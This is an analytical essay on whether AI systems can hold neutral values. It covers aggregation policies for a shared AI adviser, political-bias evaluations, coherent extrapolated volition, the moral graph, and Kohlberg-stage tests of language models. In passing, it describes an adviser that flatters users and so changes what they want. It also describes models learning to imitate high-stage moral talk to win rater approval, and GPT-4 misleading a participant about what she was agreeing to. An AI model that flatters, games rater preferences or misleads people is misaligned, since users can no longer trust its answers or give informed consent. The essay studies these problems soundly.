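Defenders of maturity rankings have a reply that doesn't require them to prove that the top of their scale is best. However designers choose an AI system's values, the defenders can say, the choice will favour some people's outlooks over others. A critic who objects to ranking is then objecting to something that her own preferred design would also do. This no-neutral-ground reply has three premises and a conclusion:

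1. People whose outlooks conflict will ask an AI system for help with the things they disagree about, and it has to respond somehow, even if only by refusing.
2. Every policy for responding suits some outlooks better than others.
3. Choosing a policy therefore ranks outlooks.
4. So the fact that a maturity ranking ranks outlooks can't by itself be what is wrong with it.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is less obvious, because majority rule looks neutral, and so does letting each user decide.

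### Six policies for one town

Suppose 100 people in a town share an AI adviser. Users often ask it about one kind of problem: a woman has a job offer abroad, and her elderly father wants her to stay and look after him. The designers must decide how much weight the adviser gives the father's claim, from 0 (only her plans matter) to 10 (only his needs matter). The town has three outlooks, loosely based on Shweder's three ethics:

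- 48 individualists think adults should mostly follow their own plans, and want a weight of 2.
- 20 devout people think honouring a parent is a sacred duty but that God may call someone elsewhere, and want 7.
- 32 family-first people think children owe their parents care before almost anything else, and want 9.

The table shows how far each group ends up from the weight it wants.

| Policy | Weight | Individualists | Devout | Family-first |
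|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most popular view | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Adopt the weight that wins every head-to-head vote | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Average everyone's weights | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Defer to each user | 2, 7 or 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse to advise | None | Depends on whom else they can ask | Same | Same |
| Present all three views | None | Hear their own view and two others | Same | Same |

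The first two policies both sound like majority rule, yet they give opposite results. The individualists are the largest group, but in a vote between 2 and 7 the others outnumber them by 52 to 48. In a vote between 7 and 9, the individualists join the devout and 7 wins by 68 to 32. The devout are the smallest group, but they get exactly what they want because their view lies between the other two. Majorities can also be unjust. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, and that people might accuse a model of failing to represent human values if it resisted that policy.

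Averaging produces a weight that nobody wants, though no group ends up very far from its own view. It also rewards exaggeration, because the average rises to about 5.6 if the family-first people ask for 10 instead of 9. A designer who cared most about the worst-off group would choose 5.5, halfway between the extremes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites theorems, starting with the economist Kenneth Arrow's, which show that any rule for consistently combining individual rankings breaks some condition that seems very mild. He adds that people with few opportunities often learn to want less. A woman who grew up hearing that her plans didn't matter may ask for a 9, and the average counts her 9 like anyone else's.

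*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. This applies to an AI that refuses to advise, even though refusing seems to keep its designers out of the argument. For example, if a woman lives alone with her father, a refusal leaves her with only his opinion, though she could do without the AI's advice if she had a priest, a sister and several friends to ask.

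The row of zeros that makes deference look best covers only the advice that people get for themselves. The family-first people also care what their children hear, and under deference 48 users get advice that family-first people think is badly wrong. The individualists lose nothing, because they regard other people's family duties as none of their business. Deference therefore suits the view that values are a private matter. It also gives the father no say, because he isn't the user.

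If the adviser presents all the views, its designers must decide how much space each one gets. Equal space gives the devout a third of every answer, although they are a fifth of the town. The designers must also decide which views are reasonable enough to include. And someone who believes she has a sacred duty to her father may think the adviser misdescribes that duty by listing it as one option among three.

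The second premise therefore holds for all six policies, at least on a question that divides the town. The methods for building the system may also favour some outlooks. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward, fits moral theories based on maximising good outcomes more easily than it fits theories of rights. The town's values may also change as its people follow the adviser for years. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift", in which an AI system alters the values by which people later judge it.

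### From the classroom to AI

Kohlberg used an early version of this reply against teachers who tried to stay neutral. His 1971 paper describes a junior high school teacher who told her pupils to follow their own convictions about cheating. She raised the subject about ten times a year, and they kept concluding that cheating was all right. The fashionable method of "value clarification" would not have helped her. Teachers who used it helped pupils clarify their own values and assumed there was no single correct answer. Kohlberg thought the method useful but said that teaching relativism is itself indoctrination, because it instils a fixed belief about values.

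Kohlberg and Mayer (1972), in *Development as the Aim of Education*, criticised psychologists who claimed to be neutral because they advised only on methods and let the client choose the goals. They objected that a school's clients include the child, the parents and the public, who often want different things. They also denied that anyone can choose methods without choosing goals. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had called the technology of controlling behaviour ethically neutral because a villain or a saint could use it, and Kohlberg and Mayer asked whether torture on the rack was neutral too.

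An AI developer who claims to supply only a tool for users' own purposes faces both objections. The adviser's user and her father want different things, and an adviser that flatters users will change what those users want.

The philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar argument about whole cultures in "The Politics of Recognition" (1992). He disputed some liberals' claim that their politics offered neutral ground on which people of all cultures could meet. He pointed out that many Muslims reject the separation of religion from politics, and that this separation itself grew out of Christianity. He called liberalism "a fighting creed". He still thought liberals should defend their principles, but without claiming that those principles were culturally neutral. He himself refused any compromise over calls to murder the novelist Salman Rushdie.

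Some AI researchers hoped to avoid the problem by having systems learn values from people's behaviour instead of from a list. Gabriel answers that designers still have to decide whose behaviour to learn from, and whether to leave out sociopaths or fundamentalists. If they want the system to imitate a moral expert, they have to say who the expert is. Many researchers don't address this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 influential papers and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on people's preferences instead.

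### Kinds of neutrality

Whether neutrality is impossible depends on the kind of neutrality. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. Other writers add neutrality of justification and of treatment.

| Kind | What it requires | Can the town's designers achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | They choose by a rule that relies only on impartial standards, such as an equal say for everyone | Roughly, but several such rules give different answers |
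| Justification | Their reasons don't assume that one way of life is superior | Yes, if they may appeal to values such as tolerance |
| Aim | They don't intend to promote any outlook | Yes, though outsiders can't easily check what they intend |
| Treatment | The adviser gives the same answer whoever asks | Yes, but then it can't defer to each user |
| Effect | No outlook gains or loses followers because of the adviser | Almost certainly not |

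Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper about conflicting goals in AI ethics, explains that he did so because institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate towards some outlooks. He thought a state could still be neutral in aim, meaning that it does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine, or whole view of how to live, over another. He added that such a state may still affirm that some kinds of character are better than others and encourage virtues such as tolerance and civility. So Rawls also ranks kinds of character, but only by the virtues that people with different outlooks need to cooperate fairly.

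The second premise of the no-neutral-ground reply is that every policy suits some outlooks better than others. That is a claim about effects, and it doesn't follow that every policy is equally partial in its aim or justification. The town could adopt a weight of 7 because 7 wins every vote, without anyone claiming that the devout live better. But giving Nora's values more influence than Paul's because hers are more mature depends on the claim that her values are better.

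Fisher and colleagues doubt that neutrality is possible even in the abstract. They argue that a position halfway between left and right is still a political position, and that neutrality depends on values such as tolerance. But they grant that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept those values. That exception matters because many people whose values would rank low on maturity accept tolerance, and would object to the ranking partly for that reason.

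### Favouring an outlook without calling people immature

The third premise uses "ranks" loosely. A town that closes its offices on Sundays suits Christians better than Jews or Muslims, who may reasonably ask for another arrangement. But the town hasn't said that their faiths are early stages of Christianity. Similarly, the family-first people lose when the adviser follows the most popular view, but nobody has said that they reason badly.

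Any choice of AI values favours some people over others, but a maturity ranking also implies that the people it disfavours are less mature. James Mill could have said, correctly, that any policy for India would suit some Indians better than others, but he would still have needed an argument for treating Indians as unfit to govern themselves.

A defender could answer that the difference is only one of politeness. People who put family first may take little comfort in designers' respect for their outlook if the designers override them every time. This is partly right. A polite policy can do more damage than a rude one, and critics should look at what people lose as well as at how designers describe them. But someone whose view lost a vote can campaign to change the result, whereas designers who rejected her view as immature can treat her campaign as more evidence of immaturity.

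### Neutrality in degrees

No bridge is perfectly safe, but some bridges are much safer than others. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that neutrality too "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build on this. They propose eight ways for developers to get closer to neutrality, each with a cost:

- For a single answer, a system can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all the reasonable views, or label its answer as slanted. Refusing is safe but unhelpful, and presenting every view can overload the user and give weak claims the same standing as strong ones.
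- Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike or mirror each user's own slant, or its developers can publish its biases. Mirroring gives users control but may harden their existing opinions. Publishing a bias doesn't remove it, and people who know that a model is slanted can still be swayed by it.
- Across the whole market, developers can offer systems with different slants and let people choose between them. This works only if users know what the slants are.

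Fisher and colleagues tested some of these ideas on models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave balanced answers to 99 percent of questions asking for a political opinion. Meta's Llama 3.3 took a side in about 8 percent of its answers, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in about 21 percent. Developers have since replaced these models, but the differences between them show that one system can be more one-sided than another.

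The researchers still had to decide which questions called for balance. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69 percent of those questions, which they counted as a departure from the target. Someone who rejects part of the declaration could say that Claude was the more neutral model. Neuman argues more generally that any judgement of bias presupposes a standard for an unbiased result.

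Comparing how neutral different policies are won't settle every dispute, but it makes "nothing is neutral" a much weaker excuse. In the town, following the most popular view leaves one group 7 points from what it wants, while averaging leaves no group more than 3.8 points away. A designer who follows the most popular view needs a better reason than that averaging isn't perfectly neutral either.

### Fair procedures and the people who lose by them

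Gabriel accepts that no set of AI values will suit everyone, and he would have designers look for principles that people with different outlooks could each accept as fair. Even if designers found the true morality, he argues, they couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into AI would impose it on anyone who remained unconvinced.

He considers several ways to do this. People might already agree on some principles for different reasons, and he cites work that finds support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Or designers could ask what people would choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone in the town who didn't know which outlook she would turn out to hold might choose 5.5, to limit the worst result, or 7, to minimize the total of everyone's distances.

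A family-first resident who loses by such a procedure has reason to accept the result without changing her outlook, because her view counted as much as anyone's and she may win on another question. Under a maturity ranking, the designers would have to tell her that people who think as she does haven't yet understood the matter properly. She can't accept that reason and still think her outlook is right.

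Großmann objects that a fair process only moves the problem, because people must then agree on what makes a process fair. The example supports his objection, since 5.5 and 7 can both be defended. Gabriel also reports that a survey of 84 codes of AI ethics found that companies had written the largest share, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Procedures designed mostly by companies in rich countries may have the same fault as the rankings they are meant to replace.

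But moving a disagreement from values to procedure can make it smaller. Brothers who disagree about which film to watch may agree to take turns. People usually disagree less about whether everyone should have a hearing than about how to live, though some reject even that. Someone who believes that only clergy may settle moral questions won't accept even a carefully counted vote. Using the procedure will mean overruling him, and its defenders should say so openly, as Taylor did.

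### A reply that would excuse any ranking

Suppose a government orders the town's adviser to rank people by how fully they submit to its clergy's rulings, and to give most weight to those who submit completely. Critics protest that this privileges one outlook. The officials answer, just as Kohlberg's defenders do, that the adviser has to respond somehow, that every policy suits some outlooks better than others, and that ranking therefore can't be the fault.

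An argument that works equally well for opposite conclusions can't support either. People with quite different ideals have started from the same premise. In a 1984 opinion piece for Education Week, a writer called value-neutral schooling impossible and an unworthy goal, and said it insulted the spiritual heritages of a pluralistic society. The Catholic Education Resource Center also disputes the neutrality of values clarification. Its article retells a story about an eighth-grade teacher who asked her students what they loved to do. Their top answers were "sex, drugs, drinking, and skipping school".

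Kohlberg would have shared the teacher's dismay, but he and a Catholic school wouldn't agree on what she should teach instead. Kohlberg and Mayer saw that the failure of neutrality did not settle that question. They went on to offer psychological evidence and moral argument that education should aim at development through the stages. Their case therefore depends on whether the higher stages are better.

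### What survives of the reply

The reply refutes one common complaint, that a proposal must be unfair if some outlooks do worse under it, because every proposal disadvantages some outlooks. A critic who thinks an AI system shouldn't favour the values people would hold after long reflection has to say what it should follow instead, and who would lose as a result. If she prefers deference to each user, she should explain what happens to people like the father, and if she prefers a vote, she should say which kind and how it would protect minorities.

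If no choice of AI values is neutral, policies still have to be compared by how much each group loses, whether designers can give the losers a reason they could accept, and whether the losers can get the policy changed. A maturity ranking might do well on the first criterion, but it starts at a disadvantage on the other two.

The reply does not answer the charge of construct bias. The devout reader who disputes Richard's scores is saying that this scale puts the wrong thing at the top, not asking for a scale without a top.

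### Neutrality by executive order

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that US agencies buy. It requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

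In two respects, the order is more modest than its title. The word "intentionally" makes it mostly a demand for neutrality of aim, the kind Rawls thought possible. The order also lets companies comply by disclosing, for example, a model's evaluations or its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Fisher and colleagues similarly suggest publishing a system's biases.

The order's examples are one-sided, however. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and lists related ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, but it names no right-wing dogma. An official who follows it closely will have to identify right-wing slants without its guidance.

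Trump's supporters can answer that the order corrects an existing slant, and Fisher and colleagues cite research that found a liberal bias in most models of the time. But correcting a slant requires a view of where the middle is. If supporters defend the order by saying nobody is neutral, they give up the standard they used to call the earlier models biased.

In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write the two requirements into contracts, and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In another order that month, Trump criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which covers unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. He said the law might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The dispute is partly about which kind of neutrality matters, equal effects across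 groups or accuracy.

### Testing models for even-handedness

Developers had meanwhile begun to publish their own tests. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI described a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A second model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering only one side and dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts biased the models' answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

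Anthropic took a different approach in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, for instance an argument for each party's health policy. A grading model then checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. These are the percentages of pairs that it judged even-handed:

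| Model | Even-handed pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66 |

The spread between 66 and 97 supports the view that neutrality comes in degrees and developers can influence it. Anthropic also published its test so others could run it. But each company wrote its own test and used one of its own models as the main grader, so people with no stake in the results need to check them.

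Both tests mostly measure how evenly a model treats the two sides of American politics, so they are little help in judging how it treats outlooks that neither side represents. In the town, the adviser could get a perfect score on a test that compared its answers to the individualists with its answers to the family-first people, even if it never mentioned a sacred duty. Neuman warns that a model that consistently appeals to rights, tolerance and reducing harm may be expressing cosmopolitan liberalism, or the professional norms of universities and technology companies. He says these values may be defensible, but calling the model unbiased makes one historical morality the baseline for judging all the others.

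Buyers may not look closely at a model's values. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives, relying on the company's claim that its training method, which has a model follow a set of written principles, aligns it with human values. They say nobody had independently evaluated the method. They also worry that the growing use of AI models in place of human evaluators leaves people fewer ways to dispute the values a system follows. A devout user who thinks an answer misrepresents her faith could explain the mistake to a human panel, but not to an automated test.

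## Judging AI proposals that favour wiser or more mature values

Some AI researchers want a system to follow people's wiser values instead of their present wishes, so they need a way to tell which values are wiser. Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would predict what people would want after growing wiser. The moral graph is built from judgments by members of the public about which values are wiser. Other researchers have scored language models on Kohlberg's stages.

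| Proposal | Who ranks | What they rank | What the ranking decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI, by predicting how people would change | People's present wishes against the wishes they would grow into | What an extremely powerful AI does, including what replaces it |
| The moral graph | Members of the public, judging stories by a language model | Values that participants describe in interviews | Which values a chatbot follows in a given situation |
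| Moral-development tests for models | Researchers, often using another language model as scorer | Models' answers to dilemmas | Little so far, though developers could use the scores in training |

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A gives him what he asked for but not what he wanted. Yudkowsky defines Fred's volition as what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

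Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should predict what all humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, so it disregards the plan.

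The AI would also predict what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", after years of living and arguing with one another, because people don't mature in isolation. It would act where these predicted wishes agree and otherwise leave the future open. Preventing something would require less agreement than steering people towards a particular future.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to allow for moral growth because he thought humanity's morals had improved greatly over a few thousand years and might still have far to go. He asked whether people a few years later might see us as barbarians. When John Stuart Mill defended despotism over "barbarians", he did not ask whether later people might see Victorian Britain the same way.

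### Yudkowsky's safeguards

Many of his safeguards limit the influence of the programmers, whom he calls "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He wouldn't let them build in a list of moral principles, or even a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong himself.

He also considered giving wiser and kinder people more influence, but strongly disliked the idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He thought that programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the best people aren't good enough, the AI has to predict how they would improve, and then it may as well do so for everyone. His view conflicts with Mill's proposal to give graduates extra votes.

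Another safeguard is to imagine an opponent in the same position. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He couldn't expect them to accept "be less religious", just as he wouldn't accept "follow the Qur'an" from them. But each side could advise the other to distrust its present opinions and include the whole world, and he tries to follow that advice himself. This is a good test for partisanship because it excludes any rule a designer would accept only when his own side applies it.

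He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. Programmers could switch the AI off before the final decision to let it act, but they couldn't keep adjusting it until they liked the answer.

### Whether people can contest their own predicted growth

Yudkowsky doesn't say which outlook ranks highest, so it is hard to accuse him of favouring his own. But somebody has to define "knew more" and "grown up" before the AI can predict what people would want, and he admits that the programmers' starting point may have a huge effect on the result. The activist Horowitz moved towards conservatism and the activist Brock towards liberalism, and both felt they had grown. An AI that predicted both paths would find no agreement and should leave the matter open.

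That protection works only if the AI predicts both paths. Suppose its designers count reading science and debating strangers as ways of learning, but not prayer or years of service to a teacher. The AI might then predict that everyone's values would develop in much the same direction, and treat the effect of its designers' assumption as if it were agreement among humankind. This would be construct bias in how people are assumed to mature, even though nobody had specified which values count as mature.

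The elitist charge could apply to how the AI weighs wishes. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. If strengths added up, which he doesn't claim, each member of the minority would need to care more than six times as much. He would also give more weight to wishes that rest on a "more settled philosophy", and educated people have usually had more practice at making their opinions consistent. The prediction should narrow that gap, because it estimates what everyone would want if they had time to think. By the time he finished the essay, he had become less sure of these weighting rules, and he said he might drop the whole proposal the following year.

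The claim to authority worries me more than either of these. Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over "when people are grown enough to handle it", which means when their decisions roughly match their volitions. But the AI works out those volitions, so it also judges whether people are ready. The League of Nations gave its Mandatories much the same position when it asked whether a people could "stand alone".

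People who disagreed with the AI would also find it hard to argue back. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies instead of consulting an oracle. He called it silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. He also said that nobody has to adopt the AI's opinions, but that helps little if the AI has already overruled their objection.

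Yudkowsky said that in ordinary life, a friend's disagreement should be final once they have heard the argument, because people are too unreliable at predicting others and too keen to interfere. He thought an AI would need different precautions. A superhuman AI might predict Fred far better than a friend could, but Estlund's question to the wise would still apply, since knowing what Fred will think in thirty years doesn't obviously give anyone the right to act on it today.

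### How the moral graph works

Twenty years later, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman objected that Yudkowsky's approach treats people as black boxes whose wishes a machine has to guess. They wanted to ask people directly and publish the result for anyone to inspect.

Theirs is openly a maturity ranking. They reject averages and popular votes because these would pick the "fat middle of wisdom" and miss what people learn as they go through life. The process has five steps:

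1. A participant chooses a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4, OpenAI's model, interviews the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If she replies with a slogan, it asks about choices she has made or people she admires.
2. GPT-4 writes a value card, which has a title and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, includes moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. The participant can ask for changes.
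3. GPT-4 picks out cards that could be more or less wise versions of each other, and writes stories about people who used to live by one value and now live by another.
4. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.
5. If most voters say yes and few disagree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph is the collection of these arrows, each with the situation it applies to.

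Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value "wiser" than an old one if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one in a given situation. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against another concern. Kohlberg similarly claimed that each stage solves problems the one below can't. But he decided the order of the stages himself, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues have participants vote on which values are wiser.

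To find the winners, the researchers use PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. Suppose three values each have an arrow to value A, and A has an arrow to value D. A has three arrows pointing to it and D has only one, so A would win a simple count. PageRank passes most of each value's score along its arrow. With the usual settings, the scores before rescaling are:

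- each of the first three values: 0.15
- A: 0.15 + 0.85 × (3 × 0.15) = 0.53
- D: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60

D wins because it inherits much of the support that A collected. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for a referral and following the chain of recommendations. A value that few people thought of can therefore win, but one mistaken arrow late in the chain can also change the winner.

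### The trial with 500 Americans

OpenAI funded a trial with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They answered questions about a girl considering an abortion, a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The typical participant took 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

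About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well. Participants also saw their value placed between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 percent thought its position was fair. That is impressive for a ranking, though finding a result fair isn't quite the same as agreeing with it.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's own report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, gives the results by party. Republicans and Democrats described slightly different values, but in many cases they agreed that a third value was wiser than either side's. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the researchers dropped only 2 because people disagreed about the direction. Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted even more strongly than Democrats did, and were more willing to trust the process to produce a wise ChatGPT.

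This counts against a simple version of the partisan charge, since conservatives evidently didn't feel the process treated them as immature. It is weaker evidence that the parties agree about each arrow. Five hundred people judged three stories each, so the 100 arrows received at most 15 judgements each on average, perhaps four or five of them from Republicans. A party split on one arrow would be easy to miss. The institute also points out that participants had judged only the process, and it expects satisfaction to fall once the graph affects real conversations.

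The elitist charge is largely untested, because the researchers didn't match the sample by income. They said they hoped to examine income later, and one result suggests that they should. Participants ranked igniting a child's curiosity as wiser than instilling discipline. In *Class and Conformity* (1969), the sociologist Melvin Kohn found that middle-class American parents tended to value self-direction in their children, while working-class parents put more weight on obedience. If working-class participants ranked discipline as wiser, the overall majority could hide their disagreement.

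Klingefjord and colleagues partly answer the charge of elitism by counting people as experts if they have lived through the problem, whatever their education. They used GPT-4 to identify 60 participants interviewed about the abortion question who had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in this group, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, though it slipped slightly when values were ranked by direct votes. But only 22 percent of the group expressed that value, and the group produced 20 different values, so it is a stretch to call one of them the expert view.

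### Who wrote the stories

Klingefjord and colleagues say the stories could be biased because GPT-4 wrote them, and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. The risk seems serious, because they designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. In the homework story, a parent explains that curiosity can drive growth and achievement better than discipline alone. A reader who sees a gain in wisdom may be responding to the parent's explanation more than to the two values.

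Researchers could check this by giving half the participants a reversed story, in which an equally thoughtful parent learns that curiosity soon fades without discipline. If most people also thought this parent had become wiser, the arrow would mainly be evidence of GPT-4's ability to write persuasive stories.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied only Americans, because of the cost, and don't know whether the process would work as well in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. They have no solution for disputes in which one side has to lose. When they published, they did not yet know whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph.

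### One participant's answer about abortion

One published interview transcript shows how an outlook can change before it enters the graph. The participant began by saying the girl shouldn't have an abortion, because life is sacred and it would be murder. In answer to GPT-4's question about her own decisions, she said she had once thought she was pregnant at college and would have had an abortion. She said she had since "matured" in her faith and was no longer pro-choice.

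GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. A Christian woman objected that this was right only for Christians, since she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card concerned her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she then accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". But the institute says it wants a single model for people of all ideologies and cultures, so GPT-4's reply misled her about what she was agreeing to.

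Her card joined a group of religious values in the graph. The winning value in that group was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. She had made a claim about what abortion is and which religion is true, but the graph ended up recording that people's religions matter to them, which a secular liberal could happily accept.

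Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as progress because they think slogans such as "Abortion is murder" hide more personal values that people on both sides can recognise. That may well be true of someone repeating a slogan. But they call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another, which also makes "every adult should have a vote" ideological. A format that accepts only what a person finds meaningful suits people who think of religion as a personal path, but it excludes the belief that one religion is true for everyone. The charge of parochialism is partly justified here, because no later vote can restore what the card left out.

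The arrows also don't record her own story. She felt she had matured by coming to oppose abortion, but participants voted on stories that GPT-4 invented. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest using people's real changes of mind in future. That would be better, but they would then have to deal with people who felt they had matured in opposite directions.

For now the graph has little effect on anyone. The institute has larger ambitions for it, including laws requiring models used in finance or medicine to show "human moral equivalence", meaning the integrity and foresight we would hope for in a person doing the same job. A bias in the graph might then affect which systems could legally advise patients.

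### Full-stack alignment

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later extend the approach from chatbots to companies, markets and governments in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They worry that institutions distort what people care about. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily active users and the market responds only to quarterly revenue.

As a remedy, they propose "thick models of value", which record why people hold a value and how it relates to other values. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling people what to say. They cite the rejection of slavery, which a bare list of preferences can't distinguish from a change in taste.

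To recognise such improvements, they would ask whether a new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains which of two conflicting values should come first. They would judge this "from the perspective of the valuer" or of the moral community. This avoids some of the problems with Kohlberg's scale. Richard, who moved from a religious view of life's value to a secular one, could decide for himself whether he had improved. Even if he decided that he had, a devout reader who still held his earlier view wouldn't rank below him.

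But Richard at sixteen might have called the same change a loss of faith, so researchers would have to decide which version of him to ask. If they left the judgement to the community, its most powerful members might speak for everyone, which is the problem Lukes saw in Walzer's example of the villagers.

The comparison with grammar also makes the filter sound more neutral than it is. Edelman and colleagues want to keep out passing fads, addictions and goals that are only a means to something else, and few people would object. But they also discuss admitting only principles that people can justify to one another, for example with reasons nobody could reasonably reject. Under that option, a duty that rests only on God's command might fail, much as it fails to count as postconventional on the DIT. They list several other options and describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, so it is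 too early to say which outlooks would be excluded. The stakes would be higher than with the moral graph, because Edelman and colleagues want the same representation of values to guide personal assistants, negotiations, markets and regulators.

### Giving moral-development tests to language models

Researchers have also ranked the models themselves. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023), Tanmay, Khandelwal and colleagues gave the DIT to several models. GPT-3 scored no better than random answers, while GPT-4 had the highest postconventional score, about the same as a typical graduate student's. A 2024 follow-up, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, tested three models in six languages. All three had much lower postconventional scores in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese.

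A model may seem less mature in Hindi because it interprets the wording less accurately, or because it learned different moral ideas from Hindi texts. It seems less likely that the model becomes less mature when the language changes. Psychologists face the same two possibilities, wording and different moral ideas, when they compare people's scores across cultures.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues tested 13 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026). They gave each model six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other language models assign its answers to Kohlberg's stages. They then compared the more than 600 answers with what they describe as the typical human pattern.

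| Stage | Models' answers (%) | Typical human figure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | about 5 |
| 2 | 1 | about 10 |
| 3 | 3 | about 15 |
| 4 | 10 | about 50 |
| 5 | 55 | about 15 |
| 6 | 31 | about 5 |

86 percent of the models' answers were postconventional, compared with about 20 percent for people. Even the lowest-scoring model averaged stage 5. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher raised the average from 5.20 to 5.61, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

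Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think that developers train models to produce answers human raters approve of, and that raters prefer answers that mention dignity, rights and universal principles. A model could therefore learn to talk like a stage 6 reasoner without having developed as a person does.

### How much the 2026 study shows

The human baseline needs caution. Kasat and colleagues take it from the Moral Machine experiment and the wider literature on moral development. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It recorded their choices but didn't score their reasons, so we can't use it to estimate how many people reason at each stage. The general contrast between the models and people is still believable, because Kohlberg's interviewers rarely found postconventional reasoning. The study also reports the size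 of that difference inconsistently, as about 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and above 0.60 for every model in another.

Kasat and colleagues also criticise the models for each staying at about the same stage across all six dilemmas, which they take to mean that the models weren't responding to the particular problem. But Kohlberg's theory predicts that a person's answers will be fairly consistent, and Boyes and Walker counted such consistency in the theory's favour. The 2023 researchers, by contrast, took inconsistency across dilemmas as a sign of gaps in their models' understanding. If consistent and inconsistent scores both count against a model, we can't use the scores to judge whether it understands.

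Another finding was that some models gave higher-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Such a mismatch would be a serious fault, but on Kohlberg's account a choice alone has no stage, at least below the top of the scale, so anyone who labels a choice as low-stage has already decided what a mature person would do.

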